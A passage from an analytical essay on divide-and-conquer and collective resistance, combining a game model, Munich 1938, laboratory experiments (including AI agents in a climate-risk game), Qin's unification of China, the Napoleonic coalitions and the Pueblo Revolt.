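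Good protection can also make a polity less willing to help others. In one of the paper's examples with three polities, the second has a 60% chance of being attacked next, and would lose 1 by surrendering or 0.5 by fighting beside one ally. If nobody will help it later, its expected loss from waiting is 0.6, so it fights now to defend the first polity, losing only 0.5. If the third polity is sure to help it later, its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.3, so it doesn't defend the first. Che and colleagues apply this to Ukraine, whose neighbours in NATO had an alliance to fall back on. They do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion. Those neighbours also gave Ukraine a great deal of help, though they did not send their armies.

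### Munich

Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938. That September he threatened to invade Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, its German-speaking border areas. At Munich the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to a timetable and terms for the takeover, according to *What's the context? 30 September 1938* (2013), by the British government's historians. History Today's *The Munich Conference* reports that no Czech representative was invited. With no ally willing to fight, the Czech government gave in, as the first polity does in the model.

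Chamberlain described Britain's choice in terms close to the model's. In a broadcast during the crisis (reproduced by Beers and Politics), he said that Britain could not go to war simply for the sake of a small nation with a powerful neighbour, but that a nation bent on dominating the world by fear of its force "must be resisted". In his speech closing the parliamentary debate on the agreement (included in Macmillan's *Seeking a Diplomatic Solution*), he called the idea that Germany wanted to dominate Europe "a perfectly intelligible view" and accepted that war had to come if that view was right. He evidently thought it was wrong. According to an Australian diplomatic record, *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives*, he was convinced after his talks with Hitler that Hitler's objectives were limited.

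On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Two days later, in a speech that ibiblio reproduces, Chamberlain asked whether this was "the last attack upon a small State" or whether others would follow. He thought something could be said for Germany's earlier moves, but not for this one. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, explained that until then Hitler could claim to be uniting Germans, but now he had brought 8 million Czechs under his rule.

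Halifax also came close to stating the bystander's rule when he said that states which thought a direct attack on themselves unlikely weighed that small danger against the risk of being drawn into other people's wars. Once they saw no guarantee against successive attacks, he said, "the scale tips the other way". By 23 March, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Nazi Aims at Domination*, Chamberlain was asking whether Germany meant to dominate Europe "by successive steps". On 31 March he promised to support Poland, and a treaty of mutual assistance followed in August (both are in ibiblio's *The British War Blue Book*). Britain went to war over Poland on 3 September.

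*Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. On this account, they believed that the military balance had already shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade, so they made concessions to delay the war until then. This challenges the reading that the events so far suggest, in which the government misread the first attack and corrected itself after the second.

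If Ripsman and Levy are right, Britain already put *φ* close to 1 and stayed out because fighting in 1938 looked too likely to fail. The model can't represent this properly, because its polities never become stronger by waiting. Some of what Chamberlain said in March 1939 supports their view. He said that nothing Britain, France or Russia could have done would have saved Czechoslovakia, and that Britain had sped up its defence programme after Munich. But he was defending a policy that had just collapsed. And delay helps only the side that uses it better, and as History Today points out, Germany used the time to rearm too.

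Chamberlain's public expressions of trust in Hitler are weak evidence as well, since a prime minister playing for time would have said the same. The Australian record is better evidence because it wasn't meant for the public. The timing also counts against the idea that he was only playing for time. Britain promised to support Poland just 16 days after Prague fell, which was too soon for rearmament to have changed the balance much but long enough for the government to change its mind about Hitler. Chamberlain may well have hoped that Hitler's aims were limited and rearmed in case they weren't. Scholars still disagreed after Ripsman and Levy's article, and Barros, Imlay and colleagues replied to it in *Correspondence* (2009).

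Winston Churchill thought a treaty could have prevented the crisis. In a speech on 5 October 1938 (International Churchill Society, 1938), he recalled asking the government, after Germany seized Austria, to guarantee Czechoslovakia jointly with France and other powers. Such a promise would have given Britain a reason to fight even if Hitler's aims were limited. But France had been bound by treaty to defend Czechoslovakia since the 1920s, and it still signed the Munich Agreement. The Soviet Union had also promised to help, but only if France did so first.

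### Testing the model

Che and colleagues deliberately leave out two other causes of division, coordination failure and free-riding. The bystander sees its neighbour fight before it decides, so neither has to guess what the other is doing at the same moment, as they would in a stag hunt. The bystander also has little reason to free-ride, because the aggressor can attack it later even after losing to its neighbour.

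An appendix changes this second assumption so that the aggressor must beat the first polity before it can reach the bystander. A neighbour that fights alone then gives the bystander some protection. In the main example, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and with a cost of 0.2 the bystander can now stay out, whereas before it would have joined. Most real frontiers probably combine all three problems, so it is hard to tell from the outcome alone which one stopped a polity from joining.

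The most useful prediction to test would be the model's most unusual one, that raising the cost of attack from 0.2 to 0.3 in a laboratory version of the game makes bystanders less willing to help a victim that fights back. Free-riding and distrust don't predict this, because the cost of attack doesn't change what a bystander gains or loses by joining. The model also allows joint resistance at 0.3, so players who kept helping would not refute it. Players who understood the game and still refused to help at 0.2 would be stronger evidence against it. The experimenter would also need to ask players how likely they thought they were to be attacked next.

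For historical cases, the best evidence would be private records showing that a government changed its estimate of the aggressor's aims, and then its policy, while the armies stayed much the same. Britain's records for 1938 and 1939 come fairly close. No comparable records exist for the councils of Tlaxcala or Long Island. Counting wars would not settle the matter either, because it would miss neighbours whose unity deterred an attack.

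## Do people in experiments resist being divided?

Unlike historians, experimenters can change one possible cause of division at a time and watch what people do. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have done this with a game that the political scientist Barry Weingast devised in the 1990s to explain how rulers get away with robbing their subjects.

### Weingast's game

The game has a leader and two other players. The leader can take 6 from one of them, the victim. Half of that is lost, so the leader gains 3 and gives 1 of it to the other player, the beneficiary. The victim and the beneficiary decide at the same time whether to challenge the leader. A challenge costs 1, and the leader fails only if both challenge.

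| What happens | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader takes nothing and nobody challenges | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The leader takes 6 and nobody challenges | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary challenges | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A beneficiary who keeps quiet gets 9 whatever the victim does. Challenging brings 8 if the victim submits and 7 if the victim also challenges, so a beneficiary who cares only about money never challenges in a single round. The victim can work this out and submits to avoid the cost of a useless challenge. The leader's discriminatory offer costs only 1.

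The leader can also take 6 from each player, which brings in 12 and leaves them 2 each. This is riskier for the leader because the players then face a stag hunt. Each gets 7 if both challenge, 2 by submitting and 1 by challenging alone, so challenging is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will too.

Weingast argued that repeated play could protect the players even from a leader who divides them. Suppose that once either player fails to help the other, neither helps again and the leader robs both in every later round. A beneficiary who keeps quiet gets 9 now and 2 in each later round, while one who challenges gets 7 now and 8 in each later round. Challenging is then the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one quarter.

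But the leader can also rob any beneficiary who resisted in an earlier round. In an eight-round game, a beneficiary who never resists earns 72. One who joins the victim's challenge in the first round, and is then robbed in the other seven without any resistance, earns 21. Even if the two players defeat the leader in the first two rounds and the leader then gives up, the original beneficiary earns only 62. So a selfish beneficiary has no reason to resist a leader like this. Someone who dislikes the leader's conduct might give up some earnings to stop it, but would have to hope that the other player feels the same way.

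### What happened when the same people played again

For *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012, final version 2014), Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions with 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. They compared the results with those of 144 students from an earlier study. The instructions used neutral words, so the leader was "Person 1" and the others chose X or Y.

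Some students met new partners every round, to approximate a game played once. Others stayed in the same group for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the main versions, once the two potential victims had seen the leader's choice, they could tell each other whether they intended to challenge, in messages the leader could not read. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning.

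| Partners | Leader took money, no messages | Leader took money, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Messages alone restrained leaders about as much as the best form of repetition alone. The two together worked better, but leaders still took money in more than 40% of rounds. When a die decided whether play continued, repetition without messages produced no statistically significant improvement, even though the chance of another round was seven eighths, far above the one quarter that Weingast's argument requires.

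The averages also hide large differences between sessions. In the six sessions with messages and 50-round groups, leaders took money in from 10% to 94% of rounds. With so few sessions, the exact percentages are uncertain. The rates of joint resistance probably also understate what people achieved, because a leader who has lost may stop stealing, leaving nothing to resist.

When a leader robbed both players in the first ten rounds, the two resisted together 69% of the time. Leaders learned from this, and in 95.5% of their later thefts they robbed only one player and gave the other a share.

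Leaders also punished beneficiaries who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader kept stealing for at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary had challenged the leader in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made that person the next victim. In another 13, both players had challenged, and the leader made the beneficiary the next victim in ten. These figures exaggerate the danger of resisting, because they come only from games in which resistance failed to stop the leader. In 30 other games the leader tried to divide the players but eventually stopped, and in 26 of those a beneficiary had resisted. A beneficiary who resisted therefore could not know whether the leader would stop or punish them.

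In some eight-round groups, Cason and Mui shuffled the two players' labels every round to test whether fear of punishment was holding people back. The leader still knew that someone had resisted, but not who. Without any messages, beneficiaries challenged 30.2% of the time, up from 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

Cason and Mui attribute the increase to the leader's inability to punish, but a leader who can't tell the shuffled players apart also can't keep favouring the same one. If the thefts continue, each player is the victim half the time and averages 5.5 a round, instead of one of them earning a steady 9. Even a selfish beneficiary therefore has a reason to want the thefts to stop. The experiment doesn't separate this motive from the fear of punishment, so it is good evidence that anonymity helps but weaker evidence about why.

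### Whose promise counts

The messages only stated intentions, and lying carried no penalty. The victim's message made surprisingly little difference. The next table pools rounds from the four versions with messages, counting only those in which leaders divided the players.

| Who said they would challenge | Rounds | Both actually challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
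| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims said they would challenge in 73% of these rounds and beneficiaries in 32%. A victim has an interest in encouraging resistance, so a victim's promise is weak evidence that resistance will succeed. A beneficiary who doesn't intend to challenge gains nothing by promising to, as in the stag hunt, so a beneficiary's promise is more informative. Even so, the two players failed to challenge together in 41% of the rounds in which both had promised to.

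These messages were safe to send because the leader never saw them and nobody could sell them. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), an earlier study of the single-round game, let some leaders read the players' messages. Players wrote different messages when leaders could read them, and the leaders used them to choose their victims. In the versions with messages, leaders left everyone alone in 25% to 37% of rounds, compared with 7% without communication. Real conspirators also need privacy, which is why the organisers of the Pueblo Revolt of 1680 used secret signals.

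Letting people write freely helped much more than letting them announce a choice. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when players could send messages in their own words. Most of the benefit came from the free wording rather than from having several chances to state an intention. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while beneficiaries more often suggested giving in. The two sides still had different interests, but conversation seems to have helped victims win over beneficiaries who had something to lose by helping them.

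Polities usually make decisions through councils or governments, and a committee might bargain harder than a single student. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) tested this by putting a group in every role. Groups acting as leaders divided their opponents as often as individual leaders had, and resistance was just as common. Messages helped the groups too. This removes one reason to doubt that the results apply to polities, though a few students deciding together are very different from Tlaxcala's rival kings.

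### From students to polities

Players at Purdue typically earned between $25 and $40 for a whole session, so one failed challenge cost them very little, whereas a ruler who fails against an invader may lose his life. That should make rulers more cautious than students, but it also makes successful resistance more valuable to them, so it isn't clear whether higher stakes would lead to more resistance or less.

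The players also knew every payoff, including that two challenges always won. A challenge was worth its cost if the victim thought the beneficiary was at least one-sixth likely to help. If two challenges had won only half the time, the threshold would have been one third. Polities rarely know their chances this precisely, and their leaders may disagree about them.

The leader in the laboratory could not destroy anyone. A victim who lost 6 in one round started the next as strong as before, and the leader was no stronger. Conquest ends some of the repeated dealings that helped the students resist. But a conquered polity's soldiers and wealth may help the newcomer attack the beneficiary next, which gives the beneficiary a selfish reason to defend the victim. Weingast's game leaves this reason out.

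Other differences probably made resistance easier for the students. They had no history of war with each other, each had to persuade only one other person, and neither feared what the other might do after a victory. All these differences make a figure such as 44% a poor guide to how often real newcomers succeed. Comparisons between versions of the game are more useful, because the versions compared had the same low stakes and simple rules. It is reasonable to expect that private communication helps polities resist and that visible punishment of disloyal allies discourages them. The punishment may discourage them more strongly than in the laboratory, since a newcomer can do much worse than take 6.

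### Disasters that bribe nobody

Other experiments have no leader and test whether people will pay to avoid a shared disaster. The situation resembles a joint defence against an invader who makes no separate deals.

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose it all with a probability they know from the start. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which used the same game to test AI systems, reports that half of the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

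The failures at 10% were sensible, because a player who pays an equal share keeps 20, while players who all pay nothing keep an average of 36 each. At 90%, players who all pay nothing keep an average of only 4 each, yet half of the groups still missed the target.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know how much effort will be enough. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for the group, and every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

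In some groups the students knew that they needed 150 chips. In others they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Half the groups of each kind also didn't know whether the loss would be as small as €10 or as large as €20.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
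| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The arithmetic explains most of this. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have bought 135, the last member can save €15 by spending €6 on ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. But if the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary benefit, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a kind of stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

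Neighbours facing an invader are often similarly unsure how large an army will stop it. The experiment suggests that such allies may announce ambitious plans and then send too few soldiers, even if they agree about how terrible defeat would be. Two groups that knew the target also failed, each because one person contributed far less than promised.

A follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg), found that behaviour changed sharply around a certain level of uncertainty. No group avoided disaster when the students knew only that the threshold was between 140 and 160, but 40% of groups did when the range was 145 to 155. Threatened neighbours might therefore fail to unite even with a fairly good estimate of the enemy's strength.

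In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether late information can save a group from failing. They ran Milinski's game with 240 people in Australia, but added pledges and made players certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if their group failed. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% of them reached it, but when it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed that much.

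Some of the uncertain groups received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% of groups reached $120, but with only ten groups in each version the increase was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning had little effect. Even with the narrow warning, only 20% of groups contributed the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

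The 90% success rate with a known threshold is much higher than the 50% in Milinski's groups, although the expected loss from failure was about the same. The pledges may explain the difference, but the two experiments used different people many years apart. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three poor players had to contribute the maximum in the first three rounds and three rich ones contributed nothing. Without pledges, the rich players went on contributing much less than the poor ones. Pledges let them show they were willing to make up the difference, and groups avoided disaster much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages helped cooperative players keep going when their group fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

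### AI agents in the same game

People increasingly use AI agents to act for them, so researchers have begun to put these agents in similar situations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that competent agents, each rationally serving its own user, could produce poor results for everyone. Huynh and colleagues found a different problem when they ran 3,950 games with five models of the kind companies might deploy in large numbers. Most of the models contributed about the same amount whatever the risk.

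Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk but its usual share at every positive risk. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed much less at zero risk. Under that prompt, only Luna contributed little at 10% risk and a full share at 90%. Three models usually answered correctly when asked which choice had the higher average payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

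This habit made some groups look more cooperative than people, but mixed groups were still unreliable. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played with copies of itself, it contributed almost exactly its share and the group never missed the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six copies, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups with a more generous model could make up the shortfall, just as a coalition with spare troops can survive a desertion.

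Competition between models could make this better or worse. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents tend to copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six agents, Qwen3-235B did best because it contributed least. Groups then reached the target 47% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

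The agents could see each other's past contributions but could not exchange messages, and each condition had only ten games. No leader offered them a bribe, so the games don't show whether a model that habitually contributes its share would refuse one or accept it as readily as Cason and Mui's beneficiaries did.

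## How often did threatened polities combine, and what made it possible?

Experimenters can count how often players unite because every group plays the same game, but nobody has a list of all the occasions when real polities could have united. Researchers have therefore had to choose which cases to study, and they have reached different answers from different cases.

For much of the twentieth century, scholars of international relations expected states to combine against any power that threatened to dominate them. Most of their examples came from Europe, where Habsburg Spain, France and Germany all tried to dominate and failed. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight case studies from elsewhere, covering more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance, meaning that no single state dominates the rest.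 In *The Balance of Power in World History*, from the same project, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) report that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony, which they define as one polity's effective control over another's foreign policy. Two of the eight studies concern Rome, so the table has seven rows.

| Region and period | What happened |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria came to dominate most of the region, then fell to an alliance of Babylonians and Medes |
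| Greece and Persia, fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean during Rome's rise | Rome defeated its rivals one after another |
| Northern India, about 600–232 BC | Magadha absorbed its neighbours, and its Maurya kings later ruled most of the subcontinent |
| China, 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all the other states |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built regional empires, and Spain conquered both |
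| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China remained the leading power, and Korea and Vietnam acknowledged its higher rank |

Threatened polities sometimes combined successfully. The Greek alliance that defeated Persia listed only 31 of several hundred Greek cities on its victory monument. Thebes fought for Persia, and Argos stayed neutral. East Asia may not be a case of failure. Korea and Vietnam paid tribute to China but mostly governed themselves, and they may have preferred that to an expensive alliance against it.

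Kaufman and colleagues offer several explanations for the general pattern. One is free-riding, and another is that several powers may be dangerous at once, so that an effort to bring down the old dominant power clears the way for a new one, which is close to what happened to Tlaxcala. Weaker states could in theory copy the reforms that made the leader strong, but powerful people at home often stood to lose from them. Conquest also made further conquest easier wherever an empire could tax and recruit in the provinces it had just taken. Balances that did survive often had outside help, as when Russia and later the United States entered the European contest from its edges.

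In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject and also found strong evidence against the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

In Europe, by contrast, great powers often combined against the leading power on the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power, according to *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson's (2010) study of five centuries of coalitions. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and hostile coalitions were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets rather than other great powers' land.

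These results are compatible, because Levy and Thompson counted coalitions, while the eight case studies mainly examined who ended up in control, and a coalition can form and still lose. The finding about sea powers is less reassuring than it sounds for the polities that Europeans reached by ship. The Dutch East India Company also wanted markets, and it went to war with Gowa to close one to its competitors.

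### Wars that never happened

Any count of wars is likely to make threatened neighbours look more divided than they were. Successful conquests create empires with archives and monuments, so they are better remembered than failed ones, which often leave borders unchanged. Far more people have heard of the First Emperor of China, for example, than of the alliance that stopped the state of Chu in 656 BC. A count of wars also misses any attacks that never happened because the aggressor expected its neighbours to unite.

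This selection bias can be very large. Suppose there are 100 regions, each with one ambitious power. In 50 of them the neighbours would unite against an attack, and because the ambitious powers know this, only five of them attack. In the other 50 the neighbours would not unite, and every ambitious power attacks. A historian studying the 55 wars would find that the neighbours united in five of them, or 9%, although they would have united in half of the 100 regions.

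Some lasting unions also disappear from the record because they come to be counted as single countries. The Swiss cantons, for example, began as separate communities that promised to defend each other. The record is somewhat biased in the other direction too, since nations like to remember when they stood together, and small peoples who united and lost may have left no account of it.

Research on whole regions over several centuries suffers less from this problem than a list of famous wars does. If aggressors had regularly been deterred because they expected their targets to unite, the region would have gone a long period without a dominant power. The absence of deterred wars from the record is therefore a good reason to distrust an impression formed from Mexico and Peru, but it doesn't justify the claim that states everywhere tend towards balance. Researchers may still know most about the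 regions that produced empires, because empires kept records.

The record also looks different depending on whether one counts years or final outcomes. The table lists China once, as a victory for Qin, but for about 300 of the 435 years in that period, every state that tried to dominate the others failed.

### Qin and its six neighbours

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui asks why one state conquered all the others in ancient China when Europe's states survived Napoleon. Chinese rulers did form alliances, so the reason was not that they had never thought of them. The state of Qi led an alliance that stopped Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped Chu again in 632. Qi defeated Wei in the fourth century, and in 284 an alliance ruined Qi's own attempt to dominate.

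Qin, in the far west, was weaker than its main rivals until the middle of the fourth century BC. From 356 its rulers replaced nobles with appointed officials, granted land to registered men and taxed it heavily, conscripted the male population, and rewarded soldiers with land and honours. Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power before 356, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

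The six states in Qin's way were Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao. Their diplomats called an alliance against Qin "vertical", because it joined states from north to south, and a deal with Qin "horizontal", because it ran from east to west. The vertical policy appeared in the 330s and 320s BC. Zhang Yi, a strategist who opposed it, told Qin's king that it was hopeless, since "even blood brothers fight over money".

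The record mostly supports him. Twenty-seven of the 95 wars were attacks by the six on one another, and Qin often invaded while its victims were fighting such a war. Hui counts only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin, though not decisively. Three successes in eight compares well with Qin's 47 wins in the 51 wars it started, although eight is a small number and the allies may have chosen moments when Qin was already in difficulty.

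Qin broke up alliances by making promises it didn't keep. In 312 BC Chu and Qi were the two strongest states and had an alliance. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it would desert Qi. Chu did so before receiving any land, and Qin then handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu was furious and launched two badly planned campaigns against Qin, and Qi did not help him. Both campaigns failed, and Chu lost two cities and 600 *li* of its own territory.

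Qin also bribed individuals, which was probably much cheaper than bribing states. A kingdom will want more than its alliance is worth to it, but a minister who expects only a tiny share of that benefit can gain by selling his influence for slightly more than his share. Zhao's armies held Qin off for about two years, until Qin paid high officials at Zhao's court to get the capable commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat in 260 BC. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general, from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general meant to seize the throne. His king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and the six states never formed another effective one.

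The six didn't try harder to unite as the danger grew, partly because for most of this time it wasn't clear that Qin was the main danger. Qi became the leading power in 341 BC, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Qin then encouraged the vertical alliances to turn on Qi, which they crushed in 284. By then Qin was plainly the greatest threat, but all the others except Zhao were badly weakened too. Zhao agreed to a peace with Qin in 279, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu.

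Qi never returned to the contest. It lay furthest east, with other states between it and Qin, and it stayed neutral for decades while Qin conquered them. The historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later, says that Qi's chief minister took gold from Qin and advised his king neither to prepare for war nor to help anyone.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the region's territory. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these years, thought it ruinous either to submit to Qin or to rescue weak neighbours, because states that submitted lost their land bit by bit and those that went to the rescue wore out their armies. Hui thinks the six other states together could no longer match Qin by then, but allows that the outcome may have stayed open until the alliance of 247 BC fell apart.

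Qin's minister Li Si warned the king that if Qin kept moving slowly, the other states might recover and form another vertical alliance. From 236 BC Qin attacked quickly and used bribes to prevent a last-minute union. It conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

### Napoleon's enemies

France's neighbours at first did no better than Qin's. Historians usually count seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed. Prussia left the first in 1795, partly to concentrate on dividing Poland with Austria and Russia. Austria left in 1797, when France gave it most of the Venetian Republic in return for Belgium and other concessions. France had just occupied Venice, so this was another reward at a third party's expense. Russia left the second coalition after quarrelling with Austria and Britain.

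In 1805 Napoleon destroyed a combined Austrian and Russian army at Austerlitz while Prussia was still deciding whether to fight. He then gave Prussia Hanover, which belonged to the British king. The next year Prussia learned that he was offering to return Hanover to Britain. Prussia went to war before its Russian allies could arrive, and lost. In April 1807 Russia and Prussia promised each other not to make a separate peace, but Russia made one in July after another defeat. When Austria fought again in 1809, no other continental great power helped it. By 1812 Austria and Prussia were supplying troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

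Hui thinks the important difference between Napoleon and Qin was that Napoleon depended on other states' armies. He raised about 600,000 men to invade Russia, and allies provided half of them. Qin raised the same number from its own subjects for its final war on Chu, even though all the Chinese states together had about 20 million people and France alone had about 25 million. Ancient writers often inflated the size of armies, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the political difference was real. Qin killed captured and defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its enemies could not recover. Napoleon could not do that to states whose troops he wanted, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies and later used them against him.

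France also alarmed other states sooner than Qin did, because the French Revolution looked like a threat to every monarchy in Europe. Qin's reforms resembled those its rivals had already tried, and it could say that it only wanted its old place among the great powers. France's opponents also had Britain, which could borrow heavily to pay others to fight.

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, which changed the position of every other power. Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria offered to mediate, then joined the coalition in August. Britain paid subsidies to the other members. The allied commanders agreed that whichever army met Napoleon himself would retreat, while the others attacked his marshals. This plan addressed an old fear that one army would bear the whole attack while the rest held back. In October the combined armies beat him at Leipzig, and his German allies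 deserted him.

The coalition still nearly broke up. In February 1814 Napoleon won several battles east of Paris, and the allies argued about whether to offer him terms. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, then persuaded Austria, Prussia and Russia to sign the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March. The four powers each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately with France. Britain would pay the other three £5 million for that year's campaign, divided equally. The defensive alliance was to last 20 years. If France attacked one member, each of the others had to send it 60,000 men, though Britain could pay a set sum per soldier instead.

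These quotas addressed the weakness that Olson and Zeckhauser found in alliances, that each member supplies only what suits it. Because the treaty set a number, everyone could see who had fallen short. The money also gave each ally a reason to stay, since one that left would lose the rest of its third. The ban on separate peace resembled a promise to Prussia that Russia had broken within three months in 1807. It was more believable in 1814 because the allied armies were already in France and winning.

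The Treaty of Chaumont can't have caused the victory at Leipzig, which came more than four months earlier, and the allies entered Paris only 30 days after the treaty's date. The treaty was more useful the following year. In January 1815 the victors were so divided over Poland and Saxony that Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Prussia and Russia. Napoleon escaped from exile and returned to Paris in March, and within a week the four powers had renewed their promise of 150,000 men each. In June, British, Prussian and other troops defeated him at Waterloo.

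Napoleon's overexpansion and the coalition against him probably both contributed to his defeat. He lost one army through Russia's resistance and his own mistakes, but he raised another in 1813, and it took several powers together to beat that one. Hui quotes the political scientist John Vasquez, who credits overexpansion rather than balancing by other states. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and followers too, as Qin did, so the attack on Russia can't be the whole explanation.

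### The knotted cords

The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico had a much harder task in one respect, because they already lived under the power they wanted to remove. Spain had colonised their country in 1598. The Pueblos lived in dozens of self-governing towns with no common ruler and spoke several languages, some of them unrelated. The Spaniards took tribute and labour from them and suppressed their religion, and drought, disease and Apache raids in the 1660s and 1670s made this harder to bear.

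In 1675 the Spanish governor arrested 47 religious leaders for sorcery, had several hanged, and had the rest whipped. Armed men from the Tewa towns went to Santa Fe, the capital, and made him release the survivors. One of them, Po'pay, moved to Taos, in the far north, and spent the next few years planning a general revolt with other leaders.

The Pueblo rebels set a date in August 1680. Runners carried knotted cords from town to town, and each town untied one knot a day to count down to it. The cords were easy to carry and needed no common written language, and a Spaniard who saw one would learn little from it. Po'pay is said to have had his own son-in-law killed because he might talk. According to Pueblo witnesses, the rebels also sent word that they would destroy any town that refused to join.

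The secret got out anyway, which was hardly surprising with about two dozen towns involved. On 9 August the leaders of several towns warned the governor, Antonio de Otermín, and his men captured two runners. But the organisers learned of the arrests and started the revolt on 10 August, a day early, before Otermín could do much. Miantonomi's plan on Long Island, by contrast, gave informers forty days to reveal it.

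Suppose, for illustration, that each of 24 towns has a 0.5% chance of revealing the date on any one day. The chance that the date stays secret is less than 1% if all the towns know it for forty days, but about 62% if they know it for only four. Po'pay and his colleagues had been planning for much longer than four days, but a few leaders can keep a general intention secret more easily than two dozen towns can keep a date secret.

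The rebels killed about 400 colonists, including 21 priests, and besieged Santa Fe. They cut off its water, and Otermín abandoned the town on 21 August. About 2,000 survivors retreated south to the El Paso area. New Mexico had held fewer than 3,000 colonists and roughly 17,000 Pueblo people, so the Pueblos had a great advantage once they acted together. The Piro towns in the south did not join the revolt, however, and many of their people left with the Spaniards.

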